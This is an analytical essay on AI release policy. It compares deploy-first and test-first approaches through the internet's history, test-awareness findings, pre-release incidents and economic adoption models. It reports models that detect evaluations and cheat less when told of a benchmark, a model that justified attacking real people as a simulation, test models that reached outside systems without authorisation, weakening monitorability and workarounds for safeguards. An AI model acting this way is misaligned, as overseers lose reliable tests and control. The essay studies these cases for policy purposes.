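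Testing every capable model is a sensible rule, but open and closed models shouldn't get the same test. If testers miss a danger, the developer can withdraw a hosted model within hours but can't recall an open one. An open model should therefore need a wider margin of safety, and testers should examine it after trying to remove its safeguards, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Amodei doesn't say in his statement what result a model would need to pass.

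Özcan and colleagues propose stricter conditions for open release as models become more capable, and suggest giving the weights of some future models only to verified users. Meta tried something like this in 2023, when it shared the weights of its first LLaMA model with approved researchers, but someone posted them publicly about a week later. Each person who holds the files could leak them, so restricting the weights is better seen as a way to delay public access than as a way to keep control.

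Any rule would also have to cover developers in several countries, because an American law can't stop Z.ai or Moonshot from publishing weights in China. Amodei acknowledged that effective testing would have to be global and would require the Chinese government's cooperation. He thought a limited agreement on biological weapons might be possible, because an engineered pandemic would threaten China too. Without such an agreement, mandatory tests in the United States would still apply to models such as gpt-oss and Amazon Ergo, but an attacker could choose a foreign model that nobody had been required to test.

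## Where AI failures differ from internet failures

Withdrawing or repairing a model helps only if somebody notices the failure in time and people can still undo the damage. Internet failures usually met both conditions, but some AI failures may not, and some may happen before the model is released. However, AI developers have several advantages that the internet's designers lacked.

### Harm that people can't undo

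People generally recovered from the internet's worms. Other attacks caused some permanent losses, since nobody can make stolen medical records private again, but people could still patch the flaws and do better next time.

Releasing first depends on people still being able to learn from a failure and apply the lesson. Deaths in a plane crash are irreversible, but airlines learn from crashes because the lessons protect later passengers. Learning from failure stops working when the first failure does far more harm than the lesson could prevent, or leaves nobody able to apply it. An engineered pandemic might do that much harm, and an AI system that people could no longer correct or switch off might leave them unable to use what they learned.

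Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses irreversible threats separately from reversible ones. The distinction affects which safeguards are useful. A monitor that reviews a model's actions the next day can limit reversible harm, but only a monitor that blocks an action beforehand can prevent irreversible harm.

A supporter of early release can answer that no AI system has yet caused a disaster of this kind, and that most of the damage so far, such as scams and break-ins, resembles the internet's. The evidence that AI could do worse is indirect. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* summarises findings that models' knowledge of chemistry and biology goes well beyond PhD level, and that AI agents are increasingly useful for parts of biological design. These findings suggest that attackers' lack of expertise protects people less than it used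 to, but they don't show that an attack is likely, because an attacker needs more than knowledge.

### Where no patch exists

The offence-defence balance is whether a new capability or piece of knowledge helps attackers or defenders more. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, applied this idea to publishing AI research. They had noticed that people arguing about GPT-2 often borrowed arguments from computer security. Two master's students at Brown University, who had built and published their own copy of the model, criticised OpenAI for withholding it for several months, when people who find software flaws often wait only about a month to publish them. The team behind Grover, a model designed to write fake news so that researchers could study it, argued that attackers would build such a model anyway and that defenders needed to understand it.

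Shevlane and Dafoe thought these arguments worked for software because of how software flaws are found and fixed. Publishing a flaw helps attackers little if they could have found it themselves, and software has so many flaws that they often could have. Publishing helps defenders a lot if a good remedy exists and is easy to distribute. A software maker can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it.

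Publishing research that would help somebody make a dangerous new virus benefits defenders mainly if it leads to a vaccine or treatment, and some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against. Shevlane and Dafoe gave the example of HIV, which still had no vaccine when they wrote. A 90-day deadline works well for software, but it achieves nothing if nobody can produce the remedy in 90 days. Publishing nuclear research helps defenders even less, because the design of a centrifuge for enriching uranium doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

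Shevlane and Dafoe placed much of AI nearer to these cases than to software, because AI can exploit ordinary social habits. Criminals had already used an artificial voice to impersonate a company's chief executive by phone. Such fraud works because people recognise each other by voice, a habit that is too useful to give up and that no software update can change. Automatic detection is only a partial solution because attackers can train their systems to evade it, and checking every call would require surveillance and raise false alarms. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

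They also rejected the excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. A researcher should ask what the whole field ought to decide. This is a good answer to the problem that the baseline for judging marginal risk keeps rising.

The slow response to Log4Shell and the lasting flaws in the Border Gateway Protocol show that software is harder to defend than they thought. That is the only reason AI differs less from software than they suggested.

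More importantly, Shevlane and Dafoe were writing about published research, which anyone can read and keep. The developer of a hosted model still controls it, and they list central control as helping defenders. Their argument therefore applies most strongly to open weights and published methods.

The balance also varies by AI ability. A head start of a few months may be enough to patch a browser, but Amodei's example of a virus suggests it would not be enough to prepare for an engineered pandemic. Giving defenders early access, as in Project Glasswing, is therefore a much better defense against hacking than against biological threats.

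### Models that recognise a test

The flaw in sendmail was the same in a laboratory as on a university's mail server, so the results of a laboratory test also applied to the server. A language model's behaviour, however, depends on the text it receives, which may contain clues that the situation is artificial. If a model detects a test and behaves better because of it, the developer learns little about how the model will behave in use.

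Recent models often consider whether they are being tested. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that AISI tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before release and found that in 96 percent of runs it considered whether it was being evaluated. The figure doesn't show how often the model concluded that it was being evaluated or changed its behaviour. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Chinese models, including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, can also tell when someone is testing them.

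There is less evidence about the effect on behaviour. In Anthropic's audits, an investigator with tools for examining a model's internal workings looks for signs that the model is treating the situation as a test. In 43 percent of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, such signs were connected to a concrete choice, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three other Claude models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises Anthropic for saying almost nothing about whether those choices were better or worse than the model would otherwise have made.

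peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried to measure the effect by giving Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. It cheated in 34 percent of runs. When the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, it cheated in 7 percent. The same line barely affected its predecessor, which went from 57 to 53 percent. This was a couple of days' work, and the comparison comes from a single task. If the same ratio held elsewhere, though, a developer who saw a fault in 1 percent of tests should expect it in about 5 percent of real cases.

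*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a more reassuring study by OpenAI researchers, compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar situations during real use. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose shifted the results substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the opposite direction when it was incorrect.

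These findings are compatible, because peralice's extra line announced a test and described what it measured. A model's guess about a test's purpose may matter more than whether it recognizes the test, and a wrong guess can make the model look worse than it is. A test that exaggerates the danger delays a useful model, while one that hides the danger lets a harmful model through.

A model can also mistake real life for a test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 often justified attacking real people by reasoning, without good grounds, that they were part of a simulation.

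All this makes a developer's assurances harder to judge. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment in July 2026. The reviewers work for METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's own report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, although it removed nothing. Anthropic acknowledges, as one limit of its assessment, that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

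Models' ability to recognise tests is a problem for people who want proof of safety before release. It is also a problem for those who would rather learn from use, because developers can't learn from bad behaviour they don't notice. To monitor agents that work alone, developers increasingly rely on a second AI model that reads the agent's actions and written reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. Novara Media's *OpenAI and Anthropic Staff Say Latest Models Will Soon Be Able to* (2026) quotes a researcher at a leading AI company who fears that models smarter than people will "be able to trick us successfully".

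Real use can still reveal misbehaviour that tests miss. A model that behaves well only when it detects signs of a test will sometimes misbehave in real use, and people who check a hosted model's records may find this. But the better a model hides what it is doing, the less those records help.

### Harm before release

In July 2026, OpenAI's models reached outside companies' systems during an internal test. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) presents this as evidence that some of the riskiest behaviour can appear during pre-release testing.

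Other organisations had the same problem as OpenAI. The same month, AISI discovered that models had acted against real people during its cybersecurity tests, though they caused no real-world harm (AISI, 2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One of these incidents happened in January 2026, and nobody identified it until at least August.

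The Morris worm is a rough precedent. Shevlane and Dafoe cite it as a case of unintended harm, in which a student tried to spread a harmless program and misjudged how virulent it would be. But the internet's designers did not have to worry that TCP/IP would attack another network during testing.

These incidents are a serious problem for any policy that begins at release, because a licence to sell a model does nothing about what the model does beforehand. Anthropic's *Risk Report* says that misalignment the company already knows about, or that appears only in certain situations, is less likely to cause a catastrophe through customers' use than through use inside the company. The SAFE AI Act's tests before internal use would address this.

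People who trust testing can fairly reply that the testers made avoidable mistakes. In Anthropic's four incidents, the models ran without their usual protections against hacking, which is normal when testers want to measure a model's full ability. But the isolation that should have made this safe was missing. Improving isolation is an ordinary security problem that engineers know how to work on, but the isolation has to hold in every test, against models that are getting better at finding gaps.

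### "Pacing the Frontier"

A week after OpenAI disclosed the July incident, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement about how fast companies should develop new models. The open-weights letter, which Willison records as appearing four days before the statement, was about who should have access to models.

More than 1,200 people signed a statement, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). They included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. The signatories say the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They ask the US government to support an international effort to create those tools, but don't ask any company to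 slow down now.

The signatories were especially worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do much of the work of designing their successors. Claude had already written more than 80 percent of Anthropic's internal code by June, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). If each generation of models speeds up work on the next, people have less time to find faults in each one. If the first generation took a year to build and each later one took half as long as the one before, the fifth would take about three weeks, less time than OpenAI spent deciding whether to release a single size of GPT-2. A misaligned model might also pass its faults on to the model it helped build.

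The signatories' concern applies even to models that no customer ever uses, while much of the argument between deploy-first and safeguards-first treats release as the decision that matters. Holding back a release while continuing development could make things worse, because the next generation of models would arrive just as soon and outsiders would know less about it.

No AI company wants to slow down alone, because its rivals would take the lead. A similar collective-action problem delayed the internet's repairs, but once enough networks had adopted a secure protocol, the rest gained by joining them. In an AI slowdown, a company may instead gain more from breaking the agreement as more of its rivals keep to it. A few early adopters therefore can't make the slowdown self-sustaining, and somebody has to check compliance for as long as the agreement lasts. Some experts whom Nolan cites suggest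 a treaty like those on nuclear weapons, with inspections and limits on all sides.

Opponents worry mainly about China, whose developers might not join. A great deal of money is also at stake. Axios estimates that shares tied to AI make up about 40 percent of the American stock market. The statement doesn't address these objections in detail, and it leaves open what would trigger a slowdown, how much companies would slow down, and who would decide. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune that the signatories he had spoken to didn't want a pause, only the ability to arrange one later.

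The signatories know more than almost anyone about unreleased models, so their concern deserves weight, even though government limits would also restrain their employers' competitors. In September, OpenAI said it didn't believe the industry had solved its problems well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*).

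### Differences that favour AI

Only a few companies can train the most advanced AI models, so applying a rule to most of them is much easier than getting every network to adopt a fix to the Border Gateway Protocol. An American rule would still not cover open-weight models from abroad.

Developers also have central control over models they haven't given away. After the July incident, OpenAI deactivated the unreleased research model involved, encrypted it and cut off researchers' access. Nobody could have done that to the Morris worm, which was running on thousands of computers with different owners.

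Isolated tests are also useful, despite the leaks, and the California Report counts them among AI's advantages over the internet. The UK government's announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports that AISI's testers took minutes to find a general way around one model's safety rules, but several hours for a later-generation model. That is roughly a 40-fold improvement, but the testers could still get past the safeguards of every system they tried. Testing also takes time and computing power, and Axios reports that testers are short of both.

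AI can also help with the repairs. When Anthropic looked for tests in which Claude had reached the internet, it first used AI agents to search about 141,000 records and found three incidents. The search missed a set of records that contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records automatically, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no further cases as serious. No human team could have read that much. But Claude was checking other Claude models, so a fault they shared might affect both the behaviour and the check.

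### Early warnings and the first critical failure

People who expect to learn from AI's failures, as OpenAI did when it described progress as continuous, usually expect small ones before large ones. The July incident is good evidence for this because it was alarming and public, and people recovered from it. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reported that Sam Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that OpenAI slowed its development afterwards.

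Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think such warnings won't be enough. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that engineers normally make things safe by watching them fail and trying again, which works for AI only while the systems are too weak to overpower humanity. Once a misaligned system is strong enough to do so, it won't let people correct it, so the methods for controlling it must work the first time, on a system more powerful than any that engineers have practised on. They compare the problem to a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't reach after launch. They say governments should agree to stop anyone from building AI that powerful.

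The two sides disagree about how likely a serious AI failure is to be unrecoverable. If the chance is 1 in 100 for every failure, people have about a 90 percent chance of getting through ten failures, and can learn from each. If it is 1 in 5, they have about an 11 percent chance. Yudkowsky and Soares would reject the assumption that the chance stays the same, because they think it is close to zero for weak systems and close to one for sufficiently powerful ones. If so, a long series of survivable failures is very little evidence about the next system.

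The other side can reply that AI is unlikely to go from deceiving people badly to deceiving them perfectly in a single step, so people should catch the early attempts. Researchers have been able to watch models get better at recognizing tests, which gives this reply some support. But AISI also found that some of the properties monitors depend on are weakening faster than it expected, so the period in which people can catch a model may be short. The failures people catch also come from models that couldn't hide them, so they may be a poor guide to models that can.

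Even a clear warning helps only if people recognise it and act. Anthropic had set a threshold meant to give early warning of danger from AI that automates AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. If experts with access to the company's private data can't be sure whether a model has crossed a threshold set in advance, a less clearly defined warning will be even easier to dismiss. OpenAI took the July incident seriously but still released a more capable model, GPT-6 Astra, about six weeks after disclosing the incident.

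Yudkowsky and Soares are right that surviving many small failures can't prove that people would survive a large one. They are less convincing when they treat the outcome as nearly certain, because nobody has observed a system of the kind they describe, and AI might go from weak to overpowering gradually enough for people to react. Their argument counts against safeguards before release as much as against early release, since the critical failure could happen inside the developer's laboratory. Relying on early warnings also requires a way to make every leading developer stop when a warning comes, and no one has one yet.

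## When learning by releasing beats waiting

People can learn about a technology by releasing it and seeing what it does in use, or by waiting and studying it before it hurts anyone. The better choice depends on how much each method reveals, what its drawbacks are, and whether people can still act on what they learn. Economists' models of this decision show what each side of the argument has to assume.

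### Knowing too little or acting too late

In 1980, David Collingridge, who studied how societies control technology, described the problem now called Collingridge's dilemma. People can still control a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). The internet's lock-in is a good example of this dilemma.

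Collingridge's remedy was to choose technologies that are easy to correct and to keep alternatives available, so that mistakes matter less. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with his arguments. His advice doesn't clearly favour either side on AI. A hosted model is easier to correct than an open-weight one, but a society that relies on a few companies' hosted models has fewer alternatives.

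Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, had already worked out part of the problem for decisions such as whether to build on wild land. Someone who builds now gives up the chance to decide later with better information. Economists call the value of that chance option value (strictly, quasi-option value). A planner who compares only today's expected benefits and costs leaves this value out, so they build too readily. An irreversible project can still be worth doing, but its expected benefits have to exceed its costs by more than the option value.

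Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives over time whether or not anyone builds. In *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) accepted that the conclusion changes if people can learn only by building. An oil company may have to drill to find out whether a field is worth developing, which strengthens the case for drilling a few wells. They thought such cases were less common, at least for environmental harm, because a biologist can study a plant's medicinal uses without clearing the forest. They also asked how much building it takes to learn something, which matters a great deal for trials of AI.

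### A two-period example

Suppose, for illustration, that people can use a technology for two periods and get a benefit of 10 from each. There is a 20 percent chance that the technology is harmful, in which case each period of use also causes a harm of 60. One period of use reveals whether it is harmful.

The expected value of the first period is 10 − 0.2 × 60 = −2, but people learn from the release whether the technology is safe. If the developer can withdraw a harmful technology, people use it in the second period only if it is safe, which is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. Releasing now is therefore worth −2 + 8 = 6. If the developer can't withdraw it, the second period is worth −2 again, and releasing is worth −4. People learn the same thing in both cases, but in the second they can't act on it. This is why it matters so much that developers can withdraw hosted models but not open weights.

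The alternative is to wait one period and test. If *q* is the chance that the tests reveal the truth, waiting is worth 8*q*, because not releasing is the best choice when the tests reveal nothing. If *q* is above 0.75, testing is therefore better than a release that the developer can withdraw. Giving the technology a longer life raises this threshold only to about 0.8. The threshold is harder to reach when models can recognise tests.

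A trial with a tenth of the users does better than a full release or waiting, if the developer learns as much from it as from a full release. The trial loses 0.2 in the first period and is worth −0.2 + 8 = 7.8 overall. Even if the developer could never take the technology back from those users, the trial would be worth 6.8, still more than a full release that the developer can withdraw. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) describes the same choice for a company considering AI. The company can deploy it, wait, or pay for a limited pilot that leaves the larger decision open.

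The example also shows that option value can make waiting the better choice even when release is a good bet. If the chance of harm were only 10 percent, an irreversible release would be worth 8. Waiting a period without learning anything would be worth 4, but waiting for a perfect test would be worth 9.

### Harm at scale and single catastrophes

The table changes one assumption at a time. In the middle column, only full use shows whether the technology is harmful, because tests and small trials reveal nothing. In the last column, a harmful technology does 1,000 of damage the first time people use it, and nothing they do afterwards changes that amount.

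| Choice | Basic example | Harm visible only at scale | One failure costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone, with withdrawal possible | 6 | 6 | −182 |
| Release to everyone, with no withdrawal | −4 | −4 | −182 |
| Wait and test | 8*q* | 0 | 8*q* |
| Trial with a tenth of users | 7.8 | −0.2 | −11 or −191 |

If harm is visible only at scale, a full release that the developer can withdraw becomes the best choice. This is the strongest case for releasing first, and some misuse of GPT-3 resembled it. A small trial can also mislead, because if the harm doesn't even occur at a small scale, the trial earns 1 and looks like a success. A developer who took that as proof of safety would then release fully, with an expected value of −2, for a total of −1.

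If one failure is catastrophic, the ability to withdraw the technology is worth nothing, because the damage is done before anyone learns from it. A trial is better than a full release only if the damage depends on the number of users, in which case the trial is worth −11. If a single user could cause the whole loss, as with an engineered virus, the trial is worth −191. That is slightly worse than a full release, because the trial carries the same risk and benefits fewer people.

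Only testing is still useful when the harm could be catastrophic, but the tests have to be much better. Real tests sometimes miss harm. In the basic example, it is worth releasing the technology after a clean result if the tests would catch at least 20 percent of harmful technologies. In the catastrophic version, they would have to catch about 96 percent. If no test is that good, the best choice is not to release at all.

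### Acemoglu and Lensman on slower adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study an economy in which each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, after which some industries can't switch back, so they keep doing damage. Nobody knows at first whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes a future disaster less likely.

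In their model, an industry should switch once this condition holds:

*extra output now > chance of a disaster now × chance of being unable to switch back × value of the resulting losses*

Acemoglu and Lensman prove that, under their assumptions, adoption of a new technology should be gradual, starting in the industries where a disaster would do the least damage. They illustrate this with a 20 percent chance that a disaster is coming, an average wait of 20 years if it is, and a one in two chance that an industry can't switch back. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is coming falls to about 8 percent. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8 percent.

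The model implies that a technology that brings faster growth should spread more slowly if its potential damage is large. In the model, damage grows with the technology's abilities, so faster growth means a worse disaster. Faster growth also makes future output more important relative to today's, so the output lost to a short delay matters less. When the potential damage is small, faster growth speeds up adoption.

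The timings depend on parameters that Acemoglu and Lensman chose, and they say the true values are very uncertain. Their most important assumption is that people learn at the same speed however many industries use the technology. They defend this by arguing that people can recognise many misuses before a technology becomes widespread. That is reasonable for flaws like those Bellovin found by reading the internet's protocols, but less so for harms that depend on how millions of people behave. They accept that early adoption might help people learn, but leave that for later work.

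### Gans on learning from use

The economist Joshua Gans (2024) made the opposite assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. In his two-period model, people can discover harm only by using the technology, and the chance of discovering it equals the share of potential users who have adopted the technology. His main conclusion, that learning from use generally favours faster adoption, is unchanged in the final version, published in *Economic Policy* in 2025.

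If people can reverse adoption, the best choice in his model is to release to everyone or to nobody. With the numbers in the example above, a full release is worthwhile if the chance of harm is below two in seven, or about 29 percent. (The draft's formula gives 40 percent because of a sign error, but the line before it in the proof gives the correct figure.) Without the chance to learn, the limit would be about 17 percent. So a planner who expects a loss in the first period may still be right to release, as in the example.

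Gans's assumption about learning makes small trials look much worse. A trial with a tenth of the users has only a one in ten chance of exposing a harmful technology, so finding no harm lowers the chance that the technology is harmful only from 20 percent to about 18 percent. That is still too high to justify a full release, and the trial is worth −0.2 instead of 7.8. It would have to include a quarter of the users to break even. Gans compares this kind of learning with what he calls lab learning, in which tests reveal harm at a fixed rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. The table shows how the chance to learn changes the best amount of early adoption.

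| How people learn | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| From use | More | Less if adoption already looked worthwhile, possibly more if it didn't |
| From tests | No change | Less if adoption already looked worthwhile, otherwise no change |

Even an irreversible release can therefore be worth making to learn, if it is partial. With an 18 percent chance of harm and the same benefits and costs, an irreversible release to everyone would lose 1.6, but one to just under half of users would gain about 1.1. At 20 percent, no irreversible release would be worthwhile.

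Gans's argument is compatible with Acemoglu and Lensman's because they make different assumptions about where knowledge comes from, and either assumption can be right for a particular danger. Gans's assumption fits misuse that depends on what strangers decide to do with an AI model, but a developer can learn a good deal about a model's knowledge of viruses without releasing it. Both of Gans's extremes leave out a small trial that reveals a lot, such as OpenAI's limited release inside the company. In a June 2024 article in Business and Finance, he recommended small-scale experiments while people could still limit the damage. That advice is sensible, but it requires small trials to reveal more than his formal model assumes.

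### Speed limits and productive waiting

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a technology that people can learn about both by using it and as time passes. In the model, nobody can scale the technology back, and the company developing it knows at least as much as the regulator but is more willing to gamble. The paper proves that an adaptive speed limit gives the regulator the best guaranteed result, however the company learns. The limit caps how far the company may scale up the technology in each period, and the regulator adjusts it as evidence comes in.

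A cap works well because the company can always go more slowly. If it does, it has probably learned something worrying, and society benefits from its caution. The regulator only has to stop it from going too fast. In *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), Koh and Sanguanmoo proposed a similar combination of a tax on risky research and a firm quota on experiments. Altman and Brockman's proposed limits have much the same form. But the proof doesn't establish where a limit should be or who should set it.

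In 2023, an open letter asked AI companies to pause the training of more powerful models for at least six months. Koh and Sanguanmoo think the letter now looks premature, because stronger models have taught people a great deal without doing significant harm. They wrote this in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. Their argument is also weaker for dangers that only more capable models would pose.

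Waiting is worth more if people use the time to make the technology safer, a possibility the two-period example ignores. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Li Gan, 2026) models a developer that devotes all its computing power to safety research for a while before resuming development. Because its computing power keeps growing, the developer can later match its original pace of development with a smaller share of that power and use the rest for safety. In this scenario, developing at full speed carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Even if safety research is only about 70 percent as productive as in the main case, doing it first can still cut that chance to 8 percent without delaying any milestone by more than a year.

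The figures are judgements by a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, not measurements. Gan stresses that nobody knows how productive safety research is. If it is less than 57 percent as productive as he assumes in his main case, no policy can keep both the risk and the delay within his limits. Someone who wants to wait therefore has to show that the extra time would produce useful research.

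### Rivals and bystanders

In the two-period example, one decision-maker chooses for everybody. Acemoglu and Lensman, Gans, and Koh and Sanguanmoo don't model rival developers, and Gan includes them only as a fixed limit on delay. If a developer waits, a rival may release first, and the developer that waited then gives up the benefit without preventing the harm.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) adds a rival company. Each company earns more by getting ahead of the other, but pushing the technology further may cause a disaster that permanently ends both companies' profits. When the risk is high enough, each would stop if the other did. If each can see immediately when the other stops, they do stop, though competition may push them further than a single company would go. If each finds out too slowly, both may keep going until the disaster happens. In a simpler version of the model,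 they are certain to do so if they trust each other too little.

This explains why rival companies' leaders can sincerely want a pause and still not have one. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined. Dario Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. But in the model, the companies already know the risk, so it can't show whether competition makes people learn about harm sooner. Having more companies may also make the problem worse. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that splitting an industry among more developers shifts its resources towards speed.

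The models of adoption include harm to people who never use the technology, but only as part of the total of everyone's gains and losses. A release can therefore look worthwhile even if nonusers bear most of the harm and never agreed to it. A company that considers only its users can also find a release worthwhile when it is a net loss to society. If users bear only 15 of the example's 60 in harm, such a company would value the irreversible release at 14, although it is worth −4 to society as a whole.

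Acemoglu and Lensman prove a general version of this, in which companies that ignore part of the damage adopt too early. In their model, a tax on each industry equal to the expected harm it ignores would correct the problem. If the government can't set a separate tax for each industry, it can still help by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous industries until the risk has fallen. Both policies require the government to have some idea of where the harm would occur before anyone has seen it, which is Collingridge's dilemma again.
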